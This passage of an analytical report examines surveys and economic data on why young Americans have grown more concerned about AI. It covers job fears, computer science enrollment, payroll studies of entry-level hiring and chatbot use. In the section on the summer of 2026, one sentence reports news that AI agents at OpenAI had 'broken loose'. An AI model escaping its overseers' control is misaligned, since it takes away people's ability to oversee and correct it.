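Gallup's and Pew's findings are closer over a longer period. By the estimate above, people aged 30 and older were still less likely in 2026 than in 2023 to see more harm than good in AI. The surveys disagree mainly about the past year, and another round or two should show whether concern has begun to rise again among older adults too.

### Is the shift American?

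If young people were turning against AI only in the United States, the cause would probably be something American, such as the country's politics or job market. A similar change in many countries would suggest a shared cause, perhaps the technology itself.

Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries its question about excitement and concern over AI. In most of them, people aged 50 and older were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 59% of the older group were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of the younger group. The US was already unusual in 2025, with a gap that Pew describes as relatively small, though still statistically significant. Pew also notes that older people were less likely to answer in many of the countries. Not answering lowers the share of a group counted as concerned, so the gap among people who had an opinion was probably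 even wider in those countries.

Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026 and published the results as *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). The report's subtitle includes the phrase "growing concern in some places." In *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444, Horváth (2026) reports that Pew and its local partners interviewed more than 42,000 people between early February and mid-May. Horváth also reports that the share of young people concerned about AI is rising in many of the countries, and that concern has grown in Hungary too.

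The rise "in many places" counts against a purely American explanation, but it is weaker evidence that other countries changed as much as the US did. It could be anything from a few points to a change as large as the American one, and it covers only a short period. Pew's youngest age group abroad is also wider than the one in its US reports, since it includes people in their early 30s.

Americans are more pessimistic than most about AI's effect on jobs. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, behind only Australians and South Koreans, both at 76%. Across all 37 countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs and 25% weren't sure. People aged 18 to 34 were the most worried age group in a number of countries. Pew had asked this question before only in the US, where worry had grown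 most among the young. These surveys therefore can't show whether young people elsewhere had become more worried about jobs or had been worried all along.

The full title of the consultancy GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) also describes Gen Z in the US as "among most anxious" and Gen Z in China as "far less so." Young people in both countries have grown up with AI products, so living with the technology doesn't seem to produce the same anxiety everywhere.

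European results are mixed. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) cites a spring European Commission survey of 18 member states, in which fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. A single survey about job losses can't show that young Europeans' general feelings about AI have changed, so the article goes too far in concluding that Europe presents "the same" picture as the US.

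The survey is probably the one used in the European Commission's *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), an April paper on how consumers think AI affects productivity, the quality of work and job security. Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board* (2026) explains that the Commission added questions on AI to the EU's regular consumer surveys in March. Most people in Cyprus were not worried about losing their jobs to AI, although 35% used it at work, well above the EU average. The young can therefore be the most fearful age group in Europe as a whole even if few people of any age are afraid in some countries.

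Other results, published by CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, show the opposite pattern. Between about 38% and 47% of respondents thought AI put jobs in their field at risk, and younger people felt slightly less at risk than older ones. Highly educated people were among those most likely to see a threat, whereas the Commission's survey found the most fear among the less educated. People can think jobs in their field are at risk without fearing for their own livelihood, as a graduate with good prospects elsewhere might.

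### After the summer of 2026

Public debate about AI changed again after Pew's surveys. Horváth points out that the 37-country survey ended before people learned that AI agents at OpenAI had broken loose, and before researchers' warnings about the danger to humanity became prominent in the news. He mentions a mid-September US poll in which many people considered AI a real danger to humanity, but gives no figures by age. Pew's June survey also preceded the September debate, so its 55% does not reflect any effect the debate had on young adults.

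In research published in February 2026, Pew Research Center also found worry about job losses among teenagers, who will be the next to enter the young adult age group. They will change the share of young adults who are mainly concerned only slowly, because about a twelfth of the group turns over each year. Even if new 18-year-olds were 24 points more likely to be mainly concerned than the people leaving the group at 30, they would raise that share by only about 2 points a year.

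## Is fear for jobs behind the shift?

Most commentators attribute young adults' growing concern about AI to fear for jobs. The other main explanations are experience of using the technology and a general pessimism about the future.

The headline of McClain and Park's report for Pew ends with the words "concerned it will take jobs." But in the report, they present young adults' concern about AI alongside their expectation of job losses without saying that one caused the other. They also mention that young adults largely expect AI to weaken creativity and human connection.

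*Young Americans become more hostile to AI, fearing job losses*, an August 19 Bloomberg story republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, links the two findings more closely. It points out that young adults are starting work just as AI threatens the junior jobs in which careers usually begin. It adds that people with established careers are becoming more positive about AI, which would fit the idea that AI helps experienced workers more than beginners.

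Pew's figures only partly support that. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 between 2024 and 2026, but the share who were mainly excited rose by just one percentage point. Among people aged 30 to 49, most of whom are also well past their first job, concern rose slightly and excitement fell slightly.

Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026, and 31% said AI made them angry, up from 22% a year earlier. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup education researcher Zach Hrynowski similarly suggests that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be behind the anger, and notes that the oldest respondents were the angriest. He contrasts them with people in mid-career who play around with AI and feel less threatened by it. The age pattern fits his explanation, since people in their late twenties are more likely than 14-year-olds to be working or looking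 for work. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the survey included nobody in mid-career.

### Job pessimism and concern by age

In 2024 and June 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs in the US over the next 20 years, fewer jobs, or not much difference. The share of all adults who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. The share who expected more jobs was 5% both times, while "not much difference" fell from 14% to 10% and "not sure" from 16% to 14%.

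The table shows the share of each age group who expected fewer jobs, next to the change in the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | Fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | Fewer jobs, 2026 (%) | Change (points) | Change in concern, 2024–2026 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 | −9 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | +5 | 0 |

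Young adults had the largest rise in both job pessimism and concern. People aged 30 to 49 were second on both measures, those 65 and older third, and those aged 50 to 64 last. This matching order is what one would expect if fear for jobs were driving concern.

The match between the two rankings is still weak evidence. Four groups can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated measures would match about once in 24 tries. The ranking is also uncertain. The difference between a 3-point rise and a 5-point rise is well within the margin of error, as is the 4-point difference between the rises in the two youngest groups, which has a margin of about 8 points. And the same people answered both questions in June 2026, so an unusually gloomy sample of young adults would have raised both of their figures.

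The sizes of the changes fit this explanation less well than their order does. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more pessimistic about jobs but much less concerned about AI. Among people aged 30 to 49, job pessimism rose two-thirds as much as it did among young adults, but concern rose only a quarter as much. People in this group are now as likely as young adults to expect fewer jobs. If jobs explain the difference between these groups, either expecting fewer jobs raises concern more among people starting their careers, or something else has held concern down among older adults.

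The age groups' answers in 2026 show a different pattern from the changes over time. People 65 and older were the least likely to expect fewer jobs (63%) but the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI (59%). Most of them have retired, so this isn't evidence against fear for jobs as an explanation for the shift among young people. It does show that a group can be very concerned about AI for other reasons.

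Pew could run a better test by comparing how common concern is among young adults who expect fewer jobs and among those who don't, but McClain and Park give only the totals for each question.

The totals limit how much of the rise in concern could have come from more young adults expecting job losses. In 2026, 73% expected fewer jobs and 55% were mainly concerned. If everyone who was mainly concerned also expected fewer jobs, then about 75% of the job pessimists would be concerned (55 divided by 73), and nobody else would be. At that rate, a 12-point increase in the share expecting fewer jobs would raise concern by 9 points (12 × 0.75). If nothing else changed, that is the most this increase could contribute to the 16-point rise in concern.

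The contribution was probably smaller, because some people who don't expect job losses are surely concerned about AI too. If concern were 30 points more common among job pessimists than among other young adults, a 12-point rise in the share of job pessimists would add less than 4 points to overall concern (12 × 0.30). Sampling error makes all these figures rough, but the growth in job pessimism is unlikely to explain most of the rise in concern by itself.

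Jobs could still be the main cause, because Pew asks only whether people expect fewer jobs, not how many fewer or how soon. A student who once expected AI to eliminate some jobs by the 2040s, and now expects it to eliminate the one she is training for, would give the same answer both times. In 2024, 61% of young adults already expected fewer jobs. If many of them now expect larger or earlier losses, that could account for much of the remaining rise.

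With only two rounds of the jobs question, the figures also can't show whether job pessimism began to rise before or after concern did. Concern could have come first, because people who come to dislike AI for other reasons, such as fake videos or cheating classmates, may be more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs.

### The country's jobs and one's own

Pew's question is about jobs in the whole country, while Bloomberg and Hrynowski discuss young people's own prospects. Expectations for the two can differ a lot. A nursing student might expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs but feel quite safe about her own prospects.

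In a November 2025 survey by the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard Kennedy School, 59% of 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects (Harvard IOP, *Harvard Youth Poll*, 2025). More considered it a minor threat (33%) than a major one (26%), according to the full results (Harvard IOP, 2025). Another 23% saw no threat, and 16% didn't know. The respondents came from an Ipsos polling panel, and ABC17 News gives the margin of error as 2.94 points.

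More young adults saw a threat in AI than in the outsourcing of jobs to other countries (48%) or in immigration (31%). The share who saw a major threat was only slightly higher for AI (26%) than for outsourcing (22%).

Far more young adults expect the country to lose jobs than see a serious danger to their own careers. Pew's 73% and Harvard's 26% come from different questions, asked seven months apart, so the gap is approximate. But Quinnipiac asked Gen Z about both the country's jobs and their own, and found a similar gap.

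Harvard also asked young adults whether advances in AI would create more opportunities "for you" or take them away. Among them, 44% expected to lose opportunities, 14% expected to gain them, 17% expected no change and 23% didn't know. College graduates were no more pessimistic on balance than people who had no degree and weren't in college. Graduates were more likely to expect lost opportunities (49%, compared with 42%), but they were also more likely to expect new ones (18%, compared with 11%), so pessimists outnumbered optimists by 31 points in both groups. A smaller share of graduates were in the middle or undecided. If the main fear were that AI will replace people in office jobs, graduates should have been more pessimistic than people without degrees.

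The gap between men and women was larger. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 36 points among young women and by 25 among young men. Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to take away opportunities, but only 7 points more likely to see it as a threat to their job prospects. Answers to the broader question about opportunities may partly reflect what people think of AI in general, in which case they can't be used to explain those views.

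Young adults also worried more about inflation than about jobs. When Harvard IOP asked which economic issue they most wanted the government to address, 37% chose inflation and 10% chose jobs. But people can worry about both, and some who chose inflation may have been struggling with prices because they couldn't find decent work.

The two polls Harvard has run since then don't establish a trend. The spring edition, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), did not repeat the questions about AI. In it, 70% of the 342 students surveyed at four-year colleges said it would be difficult for their classmates to find a permanent job after graduation. But the question referred to "the current state of the economy" and didn't mention AI, so the answers show anxiety about the job market but not how much of it students blame on AI.

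The fall edition included a new question on the subject. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,024 young adults considered AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 59% from a year earlier because the two questions measure different things. AI could threaten a person's finances by replacing a parent's or partner's job, even if it didn't affect the person's own prospects.

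In *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, Peck and Talev (2026) report that 79% of young adults also called rising prices and the cost of living a serious threat to their finances. The share was 68% for both trade wars and the power of large corporations. The 64% for AI shows that fear for jobs is widespread, but not that AI worries young adults more than other economic threats do.

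### Fewer computer science students

Choosing a college major is a much bigger commitment than answering a survey. If young people really fear that AI will take certain jobs, they should be avoiding the degrees that lead to those jobs. Computer science is the obvious degree to check, because AI now writes so much code.

Students are leaving computer science quickly. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges between fall 2025 and fall 2026. It fell by 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programs, while undergraduate enrollment in all subjects rose by 0.6%. Four-year colleges had already lost 8.1% of their computer science undergraduates in fall 2025, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first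 time in 20 years*. If the two figures are comparable, four-year colleges lost nearly a fifth of these students in two years.

A 12.4% drop in one year can reflect a much steeper fall in new students, because most students in a program enrolled in earlier years. In a program with four equal classes and nobody switching in or out, total enrollment would fall that much only if the new class were about half the size of the one that had just graduated. In real programs, part of the drop may come from students changing majors. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 seniors but only 34 juniors are majoring in computer science, according to MarketWatch (2026).

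The national figures are preliminary and cover about 46% of institutions, with nearly eight million students (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). Final figures will follow in January. Revisions may change the exact percentages but are unlikely to erase declines this large.

Other choices of major fit the same explanation. Goldman Sachs ranks computer science among the majors most at risk from AI, and nursing and pharmacy among the safest (Fortune, 2026). Enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges grew 6.2% this fall, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. But students might have chosen health care for its steady demand for workers even without worries about AI. Goldman also rates management and statistics as risky, so a better test would be whether those majors are losing students too.

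Students could give up on computer science for reasons other than fear of AI. Learning News describes an analysis that compared the pay of computer science and mechanical engineering graduates from the same university. The computer scientists' advantage shrank from about $19,000 in 2016 to under $10,000 in 2024. Higher interest rates since 2022 have also slowed hiring at technology companies, and layoffs have left new graduates competing with experienced programmers.

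Computer science enrollment began falling at different times at different colleges. At Dartmouth College, the number of majors peaked in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and had fallen 19% by 2026. Grinnell College in Iowa peaked in 2022. These early declines can't have started with fear of chatbots. But at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, enrollment kept growing until 2024 and then fell 17% in a year, which fits better with a reaction to AI or to the weaker job market that arrived at about the same time.

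Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, told MarketWatch that the decline in enrollment was partly due to "perceptions around AI" and large layoffs at technology companies. Amy Csizmar Dalal, the chair at Carleton, told the outlet that enrollment also boomed and collapsed around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s and later recovered. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that computer science's share of enrollment across 1,019 colleges fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about 20 years. According to The Next Web, he considers the drop a warning sign, not proof that AI was responsible.

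New limits on federal loans to graduate students, which took effect this academic year, may also have contributed to the decline in graduate programs. According to Palmer and Knott, Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told reporters that the data can't show whether the limits affected enrollment. Enrollment in master's programs of all kinds fell by 3.7%, much less than in computing, so the limits probably don't explain most of the drop in computing unless they affected computing students unusually strongly.

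Some students may have changed how they study AI instead of avoiding it. At the University of California, the number of computer science majors fell by 6% in 2025, after a 3% drop the year before. Government Technology reports that the only campus without a decline was San Diego, which was also the only one to have launched an AI major. One campus is weak evidence, but ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes professors around the country who are busier than ever teaching AI to students from other departments. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors has begun to fall, yet the department is trying to hire three more professors. One psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University added an AI minor because she thought it would give her an edge over other applicants.

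Her choice shows why enrollment is an imperfect guide to feelings about AI. Worry about finding work can push students away from computer science and toward AI courses at the same time. Computer science students are also a small group. Only 20% of young adults in Harvard IOP's spring poll were enrolled at a four-year college, and most four-year students major in something else. Computer science students' decisions are weak evidence about the worries of young adults who have left college or never went.

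The figures do support the narrower claim that fear of AI is affecting some young people's plans. That would be true even if payroll records showed the fear was exaggerated, since students choose a major based on the job market they expect.

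## Has AI reduced work for young people?

Payroll records give young adults' fear some basis. Since late 2022, employment has fallen among people in their early twenties in AI-exposed occupations, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do or assist, whether or not the employer uses it. Employment in those occupations has grown among people in their late thirties and forties. Economists disagree about whether AI caused this difference. If it did, young people have a reason to worry that their parents lack, which could help explain why concern has risen mostly among people under 30 since 2024.

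### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford University economists, first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

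They rank occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave to the tasks in each job, and divide the occupations into five equal groups. Warehouse laborers, cleaners and dishwashers are in the least exposed fifth, registered nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and software developers in the most exposed. The ratings are based on what AI could do in a job, so an occupation can rank high even if few employers in it use AI.

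Finally, they compare how employment changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

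The first two rows show no sign of AI destroying jobs across the economy. Even the most exposed occupations employed more people in 2026 than in 2022. Among the youngest workers, however, employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations between 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by 10% in the others. Exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if employment there had also grown by 10%. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

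About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure overstates how many exposed jobs young people have lost since 2022. That growth also offset most of the decline in exposed jobs, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by 2%.

The difference in young workers' pay is much smaller. Base salaries followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI, though the records leave out bonuses and stock. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared college majors and found a larger effect on pay. Among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Graduates' earnings can fall even when pay within each job holds steady, if fewer of them get the better-paid jobs.

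*Canaries Dashboard* (Richardson), a monthly update of the payroll figures, shows that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with an annual decline. In August it was 4.4% lower than a year earlier, according to *AI衝擊美國勞動市場 年輕族群職位萎縮趨勢加速* (方, 2026), from the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia.

### A gap without layoffs

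Employers can produce a gap like this without dismissing anyone. Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers and 100 nursing assistants aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. By June 2026, 90 people have left each group, nearly all because they turned 26. Employers have meanwhile hired 100 young nursing assistants but only 79 young bookkeepers. There are now 110 young nursing assistants and 89 young bookkeepers, so the number of young bookkeepers is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the number of young nursing assistants. The bookkeepers who turned 26 still have their jobs but now belong to an older age group in the records.

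The real gap seems to have opened in much the same way, through reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and that this drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. Hiring rates also fell, and they fell more in the exposed occupations. The people most affected are therefore those looking for a first job, whom layoff counts don't include.

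### How much of the gap is due to AI?

In a summary of the revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, any of which could have held back hiring.

Their most direct evidence that AI reduced young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classifies conversations by whether users hand a task over to Claude or work through it together. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Occupations where people mostly work with Claude showed no such decline. Higher interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously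 produce that pattern.

The researchers also checked whether the gap shrinks when they account for other differences between occupations. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The margins of error are based on the uncertainty the paper reports.

| Difference accounted for | Gap (points) | Margin of error (points) |
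| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −18 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | 8 |
| Remote work | −15 | 9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | 10 |
| All three | −8 | 11 |

Accounting for education makes the biggest difference, halving the gap so that it no longer exceeds its margin of error. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare. But young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations with few graduates, so problems specific to graduates can't be the whole explanation.

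The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home while waiters could not. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points came afterward. A simple return to normal is therefore an unlikely explanation for the recent decline, but relative employment in these occupations can also change a lot without AI.

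The gap is much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, shows a gap of 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within its margin of error. The comparable figure from ADP is 13 points. The gaps in the two sources are nearly the same for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of the difference. ADP's sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% may be a fair guide to office work but is a poor guide to the whole country.

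Government payroll data also show a decline. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau records that link employers to their workers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. As in the ADP data, the main cause was a drop in hiring. Tucker measured exposure by industry and state instead of by occupation, so the 12% isn't directly comparable with the 19%. But the Census records aren't limited to ADP's customers, so an unusual mix of those customers can't explain the 12% decline.

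### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the rate increases, not AI, explain most of what the first version of the Stanford study found. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone can check the dates their argument relies on. Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. Almost half of the total decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganized their staff around a chatbot in the seven months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI didn't offer a version for businesses until that August.

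They also explain why a general hiring slump would look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stopped hiring for a year but laid nobody off, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter. Its 25-year-olds would turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would stay the same size because younger colleagues would replace the people who aged out of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel, as would be expected in a general slump.

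Interest rates are a good explanation for 2022 and 2023 but a weaker one for 2026. Someone who was 22 when postings peaked had turned 26 by June 2026, so almost everyone now in the 22-to-25 group turned 22 after the slump began. For the gap to keep widening, employers must have kept hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs long after interest rates stopped rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap was unchanged when they accounted for sensitivity to interest rates, though they say their measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss the effect on office jobs. Tucker, using a different method, estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025.

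Technology companies surely did hire too many people during the pandemic and then stop, as another explanation suggests, but that doesn't account for the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the result was essentially the same, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller.

Remote work is a more plausible alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that remote work is the more likely cause. Beginners learn by sitting near people who know the job, so a company whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them.

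Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais tested this idea in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026). Unemployment among college graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase came from jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In on-site jobs, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' disadvantage grew in 2020 but soon returned to normal. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment up to 2024. One large company they studied went back to hiring beginners when its offices reopened, but still preferred experienced people for teams spread across several locations.

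AI can do many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate. Emanuel and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when they compared jobs with similar exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind even where remote work is impractical, such as in bank teller and receptionist jobs. Both findings can be right because one team studied unemployment among graduates and the other studied employment in particular occupations. Remote work also jumped in 2020 and has stayed common since, so it explains a lasting disadvantage better than one that was still growing in 2026.

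*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of this evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that other causes plausibly drove the decline in hiring around 2022, when AI could do little, and that a direct effect of AI becomes more plausible from 2024 on. That is also when young adults' concern about AI began its second rise.

### Unemployment among graduates

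If employers are hiring fewer beginners, more young people should be out of work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026. It has since fallen to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in more than a year, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The rate for all US workers was 4.2% in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

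Among recent graduates with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, which the New York Fed defines as working in a job that doesn't usually require a degree. The rate was the same at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020. Some of these jobs pay well or lead to better ones.

Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, is the most outspoken of those who see no effect, saying there is "zero evidence of job losses" from AI (Burleigh, 2026). In *Busting the AI Youth Unemployment Myth* (Sløk, 2026), he compares unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 with the national rate and finds no sign that AI has raised youth unemployment. He adds that recent graduates aren't having a harder time finding work than other groups. In August he looked at India and the Philippines, where many people work in call centers and other outsourced office jobs, and found that unemployment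 in both countries has kept falling (Apollo, 2026).

Sløk is right that AI hasn't caused a visible rise in overall unemployment. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. But his claim that recent graduates have it no harder than others appears to conflict with the New York Fed's figures. Unemployment rates are also an imprecise measure of AI's effect on young people's work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, and India's national rate covers farmers and builders as well as call center staff.

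Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this more carefully using the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the rate by almost 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

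This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the job market for graduates in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because the comparison years go back only to 2022. If AI was already holding back hiring in the summers of 2024 and 2025, comparison with those summers makes 2026 look more normal. The results are also compatible with the Stanford study's, since young people who can't get into occupations exposed to AI may find other work.

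The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, blames young people's difficulty finding work on a general shortage of openings. EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that employers in all industries are hiring less while workers hold on to their jobs, which hurts anyone trying to get a first one. It also notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. AI isn't needed to explain a weak market for all beginners, but it could still have an extra effect on exposed jobs, which is what the payroll studies measure.

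The studies suggest that employers have probably cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI. AI plausibly accounts for some of the cut since 2024, but how much is unknown. The harm has been too small or too scattered to show up clearly in young people's unemployment.

### Could lost openings explain the change in opinion?

Too few young adults were directly affected to account for most of the rise in concern, even if AI caused the whole gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up about a third of Pew's 18-to-29 group. In November 2022, 57% of workers that age in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If everyone aged 22 to 25 had a job, and the country had the same mix of jobs as the sample, the 22-to-25-year-olds in those occupations would have been 19% of young adults (a third of 57%). The true share is lower, because many people that age are studying or out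 of work and the sample overrepresents exposed jobs.

If employment in those jobs had grown by 10%, the 19% would have become 21%. Instead, employment fell by 11%, which reduced the 19% to 17%. The missing jobs equal at most about 4% of young adults. Between December 2022 and June 2026, the share of young adults who were more concerned than excited rose by 26 points. If every missing job had made one more young adult more concerned than excited, that would explain about 4 of the 26 points.

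Even if three applicants were disappointed for each missing job, the total would be only 12 points, and the estimate behind that figure is already too high. Workers in their late twenties add little to the total. In the Stanford study, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 5 points at ages 26 to 30, within the margin of error, compared with 18 points at ages 22 to 25.

The shortfall matches the rise in concern even less closely over the past year. It grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, which by the same arithmetic is less than 1% of young adults, while concern rose by 8 points. Unemployment among recent graduates was about the same in the summers of 2025 and 2026.

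Differences among young adults give mixed evidence on whether the decline in AI-exposed jobs explains their pessimism. The decline was steeper for young women than for young men, and young women were also more pessimistic in Harvard's 2025 poll. But graduates, who are more likely to work in exposed jobs, were no more pessimistic on balance in that poll than people without degrees.

Young people can worry about AI without having lost a job or failed to get one. A sophomore can read that companies have stopped hiring junior programmers and worry about a job search two years away. News of the Stanford study may have worried some young people in this way, but its first version came out on August 26, 2025, two months after the Pew survey in which young adults' concern had risen from 39% to 47%. Employment in exposed jobs had by then been shrinking for well over a year, including most of the period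 between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when young adults' concern didn't rise.

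## Does using AI make young adults more wary of it?

Most young adults use AI chatbots, so using them could have changed far more minds than lost job openings could. Brookings, a Washington research organization, describes younger adults as the most exposed to AI and "increasingly, the most wary of it." But the exposure may not have caused the wariness, because when Gallup compared young people by how much they use AI, the heaviest users liked it best. Their enthusiasm has faded too, so heavy use hasn't prevented the decline seen in others.

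### Who uses AI, and who expects harm

In February 2026, four months before the survey that produced the 55% figure, Pew asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have over the next 20 years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on society and 37% expected a negative impact on themselves. Both figures were higher than in any older group. Figures in the table are percentages of each age group.

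| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Negative for society | Positive for society | Not sure (society) | Negative for them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66 | 31 | 48 | 14 | 8 | 37 |
| 30–49 | 61 | 34 | 39 | 17 | 12 | 30 |
| 50–64 | 42 | 19 | 38 | 18 | 12 | 28 |
| 65+ | 23 | 7 | 35 | 15 | 21 | 28 |

Part of the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exists because older people are more likely to answer "not sure." Among those who gave an opinion about society, 52% of young adults and 44% of people 65 and older expected harm, a gap of 8 points instead of 13. On the personal question, the gap shrinks from 9 points to about 3. Pew's question about concern and excitement has no "not sure" option, which may be one reason the oldest adults look at least as worried as the young on that question but not on these two.

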